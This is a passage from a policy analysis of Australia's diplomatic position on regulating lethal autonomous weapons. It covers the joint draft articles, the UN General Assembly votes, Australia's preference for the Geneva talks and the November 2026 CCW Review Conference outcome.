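In March 2022 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States proposed a set of principles and good practices rather than a treaty. The proposal restated existing law and described what a careful state should do, such as review and test its weapons and train the people who use them. The chair's 2019 summary had recorded a similar idea, based on the Montreux Document of 2008, which compiled existing law and good practice on private military companies.

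A year later the same six countries and Poland submitted draft articles on autonomous weapons, in a form much more like a treaty. The articles would have prohibited autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, including any designed to attack civilians. For other autonomous weapons, they applied the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and suggested measures such as limits on targets, duration and area.

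Australia had called a ban premature in 2018, so its support for a text with prohibitions was a real change. But it gave up little, because humanitarian law already prohibited the weapons on the list. The draft articles omitted the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. They also set no maximum area or flight time, so the commander of the hypothetical loitering munition could have sent it over 12 or 50 square kilometres, as long as the attack complied with the general rules.

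### From control to responsibility

The idea of acting throughout a weapon's life survived in the later texts, but what states had to do throughout that life changed.

| Text | Wording or content | What extends over the weapon's life |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's paper, March 2019 | Controls "at all stages of their design, development, training and usage" | Control |
| Guiding principles, 2019 | "across the entire life cycle of the weapons system" | Human responsibility |
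| Joint draft articles, March 2023 | Separate duties for developing a weapon and for using it | Compliance with existing law |
| The Group's report, May 2023 | States must meet their legal obligations "throughout the life cycle" | Compliance with existing law |
| The Group's agreed elements, September 2026 | Human command and control, limits on use, a means of deactivation, action against bias | Particular measures in design, training and use |

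Governments can agree on responsibility and compliance more easily than on control, partly because they commit to less. If the munition hits an excavator, Australia is responsible for the attack even if no Australian could have stopped it. A government can therefore accept responsibility throughout a weapon's life without promising that anyone will be able to intervene. None of the later texts adopted the nine stages themselves.

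States have disagreed about the word "control" throughout the talks. In September 2025, delegates debated what the draft text meant by "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The following March, the United States refused to accept "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care". Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, writes that many delegations considered the American phrase too weak to protect civilians. Some states had also objected that human control does not appear in existing humanitarian law. Pakistan replied that states should instead ask whether a safeguard would meet this century's problems.

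The phrase "chain of human command and control" has been less divisive. It appeared in the guiding principles and in the draft that delegates discussed in March 2026, as Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) confirms. The agreed elements also call for operation under responsible human command and control. This wording suits Australia's approach well, because command and control is about who has authority over whom. A commander who launches a munition and then loses contact with it is still part of a chain of command but no longer controls the munition.

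The elements go further than that phrase. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that under the elements the Group adopted, states should limit the type of target and the scale, duration and area of an operation, and make it possible to stop or disable a weapon where feasible. They should also guard against automation bias and against bias in data and AI models. In Australia's system, planners would set the limits on targets and operations at stage six, designers would provide the means of stopping the weapon at stage two, and trainers would deal with automation bias at stages four and seven.

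The elements exclude any weapon for which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and when to strike it. They would still cover the hypothetical munition, because its commander lets the software choose which vehicle to strike and when.

The ICRC thought the result lacked substance. It told the Review Conference that the Group had agreed on general principles of humanitarian law but not on the content of prohibitions and limits. The final text omitted a widely supported ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. The outcome suited Australia, which could probably accept nearly all of the elements without changing how it buys or uses weapons.

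### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single country can block a resolution there. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on non-binding resolutions about autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstained | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
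| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | Completion of the Geneva elements, with a view to future negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2026 | A move to negotiations by the CCW's parties | 163 | 5 | 9 | Not against |

Five countries opposed the 2026 resolution, according to 日本時事新聞: the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus. China abstained. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 states voted for the text. It remains unclear whether Australia was one of them, abstained or did not vote.

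The United States supported the first two resolutions but opposed the third. Australia did not follow it in 2025, and in 2026 again declined to join its closest ally in voting against negotiations. These votes are the clearest public difference between the two governments on the subject, after several years of joint papers.

Still, a vote in favour says little about whether a country wants a treaty. The resolutions are the product of bargaining, and a government can weaken a text before voting for it. SafeGround says that Australia was one of several states that tried to reduce the scope of the 2024 resolution. As a campaign group, SafeGround is not a neutral witness, but the claim fits Australia's statements, which consistently tried to keep the substantive work in Geneva. In 2023 Australia had told the First Committee that the issues were complex and that "We want the GGE to continue",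 according to the United Nations record. (GGE is the usual abbreviation for the Group.)

### Geneva and nowhere else

Australia made its fullest case for the Geneva talks at the consultations that the 2024 resolution had set up. On 12 May 2025 its diplomat Sean Minehan spoke in New York for 21 countries, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. He warned that a process outside the Group "would take us backwards rather than forwards" (Australian Mission to the United Nations, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). The countries argued mainly that the Group has the necessary military, technical and legal expertise and offers the best chance of an outcome that every state might accept.

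A state can prefer Geneva as the forum without opposing a treaty. Bulgaria joined Australia's statement in May, and by November it had also endorsed a working paper calling for negotiations on the basis of the Group's draft text. Australia was not among the endorsers listed in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

Australia itself complained about the weakness of the Geneva process that month. In a working paper, Australia (2025) deeply regretted that other parties had forced the CCW to cut its annual meeting to a single day and a procedural report, and demanded an end to "obstructionist tactics". It nevertheless remained convinced that the convention could deal with new weapons technologies. If a few governments can stop the parties from holding a normal meeting, they can also stop them from adopting a protocol, so a country that accepts no other forum gives those governments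 a veto over new rules.

Supporters of the Geneva process point out that a treaty binds only the states that join it. If Australia joined and the United States, Russia and China did not, Australia would accept limits that the strongest armed forces had not. 日本時事新聞 makes the same argument for Japan, noting that its neighbours' weapons would remain unregulated.

Australia's policy on landmines is a partial counterexample. States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW because the CCW had produced only restrictions. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In the same 2025 working paper, Australia nonetheless declared its "unwavering commitment" to ending the harm these mines cause and to strengthening the norms of the treaty that bans them. So it knows from experience that a treaty without the major powers can be worth having, and that negotiating outside the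 CCW need not leave states worse off. The comparison is limited, because armies could give up landmines fairly easily, whereas many of them now expect autonomous weapons to be central to future wars.

### Declarations on military AI

Australia has been much more willing to sign documents that create no legal duties. It endorsed the call to action from the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in February 2023, and the blueprint from the second, in Seoul in September 2024. It also endorsed the American political declaration on military AI and autonomy.

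The American declaration is the closest of these to the system of control. Under it, states should review the legality of their weapons, train the people who use them, and test military AI for its defined uses throughout its life cycle. They should also have safeguards, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Most of these measures would fit into one of the nine stages of the Australian system.

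Governments can agree on such declarations quickly and use them to cover decision aids, such as Athena AI, that a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably miss. But a country that breaks a promise in one faces only criticism. The declarations also leave each government to decide what counts as adequate testing, the same gap that Sanders found in Australia's own scheme. In its November 2025 paper, Australia acknowledged the REAIM process and noted that it had contributed to the Secretary-General's report on military AI.

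### Before the Review Conference

Support for negotiating on the basis of the draft text grew quickly in the last year of the Group's mandate, from 46 states at the end of 2025 to 76 by 4 September 2026. Of the 76, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of the parties but far from a consensus. These figures come from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), which tracks states' positions for the Stop Killer Robots campaign.

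Australia spoke often in these talks. At the March 2026 session, only Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil made more statements. Of the 26 most active countries, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not, and 5 had not declared a position. Governments that doubted the need for a treaty therefore took an active part, and Australia had plenty of opportunity to influence the text.

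The week after the Group finished, delegates met to prepare the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), a machine-generated transcript, records a statement by Sri Lanka that is particularly relevant to Australia's argument. Sri Lanka said that human judgment and control were essential "throughout the life cycle of such systems", then asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty prohibiting weapons that operate outside human control and weapons that target people directly.

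Sri Lanka's statement shows that states can use the idea of control throughout a weapon's life to argue for new law as well as against it. A protocol could require each party to keep test records, pass on legal limits from one stage of the weapon's life to the next, and review the weapon again after retraining. Australia already has policies on much of this.

### What the conference decided

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, with the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni presiding. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the parties agreed on 21 November to give the Group of Governmental Experts two more years to write an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

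The result falls between the proposals that governments had brought to the conference.

| Proposal or decision | What the Group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of parties | 25 in 2027 |
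| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting of parties | 15 a year |
| Final decision | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the 2028 meeting of parties | 10 a year |

The Group's new mandate is to produce an instrument, which is an advance on its previous mandate to produce only the "elements" of one. According to 日本時事新聞, the Group must explain how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and consider whether states need to codify or develop that law. In its 2028 report, it must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. However, the decision does not contain the word "negotiate", and any party can still block a recommendation for a protocol.

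CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from major arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. The parties at the meeting also could not agree on an agenda or rules of procedure, and they dropped the opening part of their final declaration. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity, but saw a strong signal in the large number of states that had spoken in favour of negotiations.

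### Where Australia stood

Halfway through the conference, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). It is unclear whether Australia was one of them, or what its delegation said during the week.

Australia's earlier record suggests that it probably was not. Australia did not join the November 2025 call for negotiations, and SafeGround wrote that year that Australia still insisted new international law was unnecessary. In its own paper that November, Australia promised to do its "utmost" for a successful outcome from the Group but did not state what form the outcome should take. Australia could still have changed its policy in 2026, and its refusal to vote against negotiations in October is some evidence of flexibility. But if the government had reversed a position it had held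 since 2017, it would have had good reason to announce the change.

New Zealand, a close partner of Australia, told the preparatory meeting that it was "high time to move from deliberation towards the negotiation" of binding rules. Two months later, it and six other countries proposed drafting a protocol within a year. They argued that states should settle their remaining disagreements during negotiations rather than in another round of discussion. New Zealand also sent experts to Australia's 2024 meeting on weapons reviews, so it evidently saw no conflict between improving national reviews and wanting a treaty.

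The United States argued for a non-binding document. In its working paper of 4 November, it said states could update such a document as technology and military practice changed, and apply it without waiting for ratifications. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions, and that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians.

Australia shares most of the American reasoning. Both governments have argued in the talks that existing law is adequate and that autonomy may save lives, and they wrote the 2022 and 2023 proposals together. Australia is closer to New Zealand on procedure. It has supported the General Assembly resolutions, wants observers such as campaign groups to take part fully in CCW meetings, and objects when other states obstruct them. It has therefore helped to keep the talks going without committing to the result that most other participants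 want.

That will become harder to sustain, because for the Group to agree on its 2028 report, every delegation, including Australia's, will have to accept or reject a specific recommendation on whether the instrument should be binding. The Group meets again in 2027, from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September.
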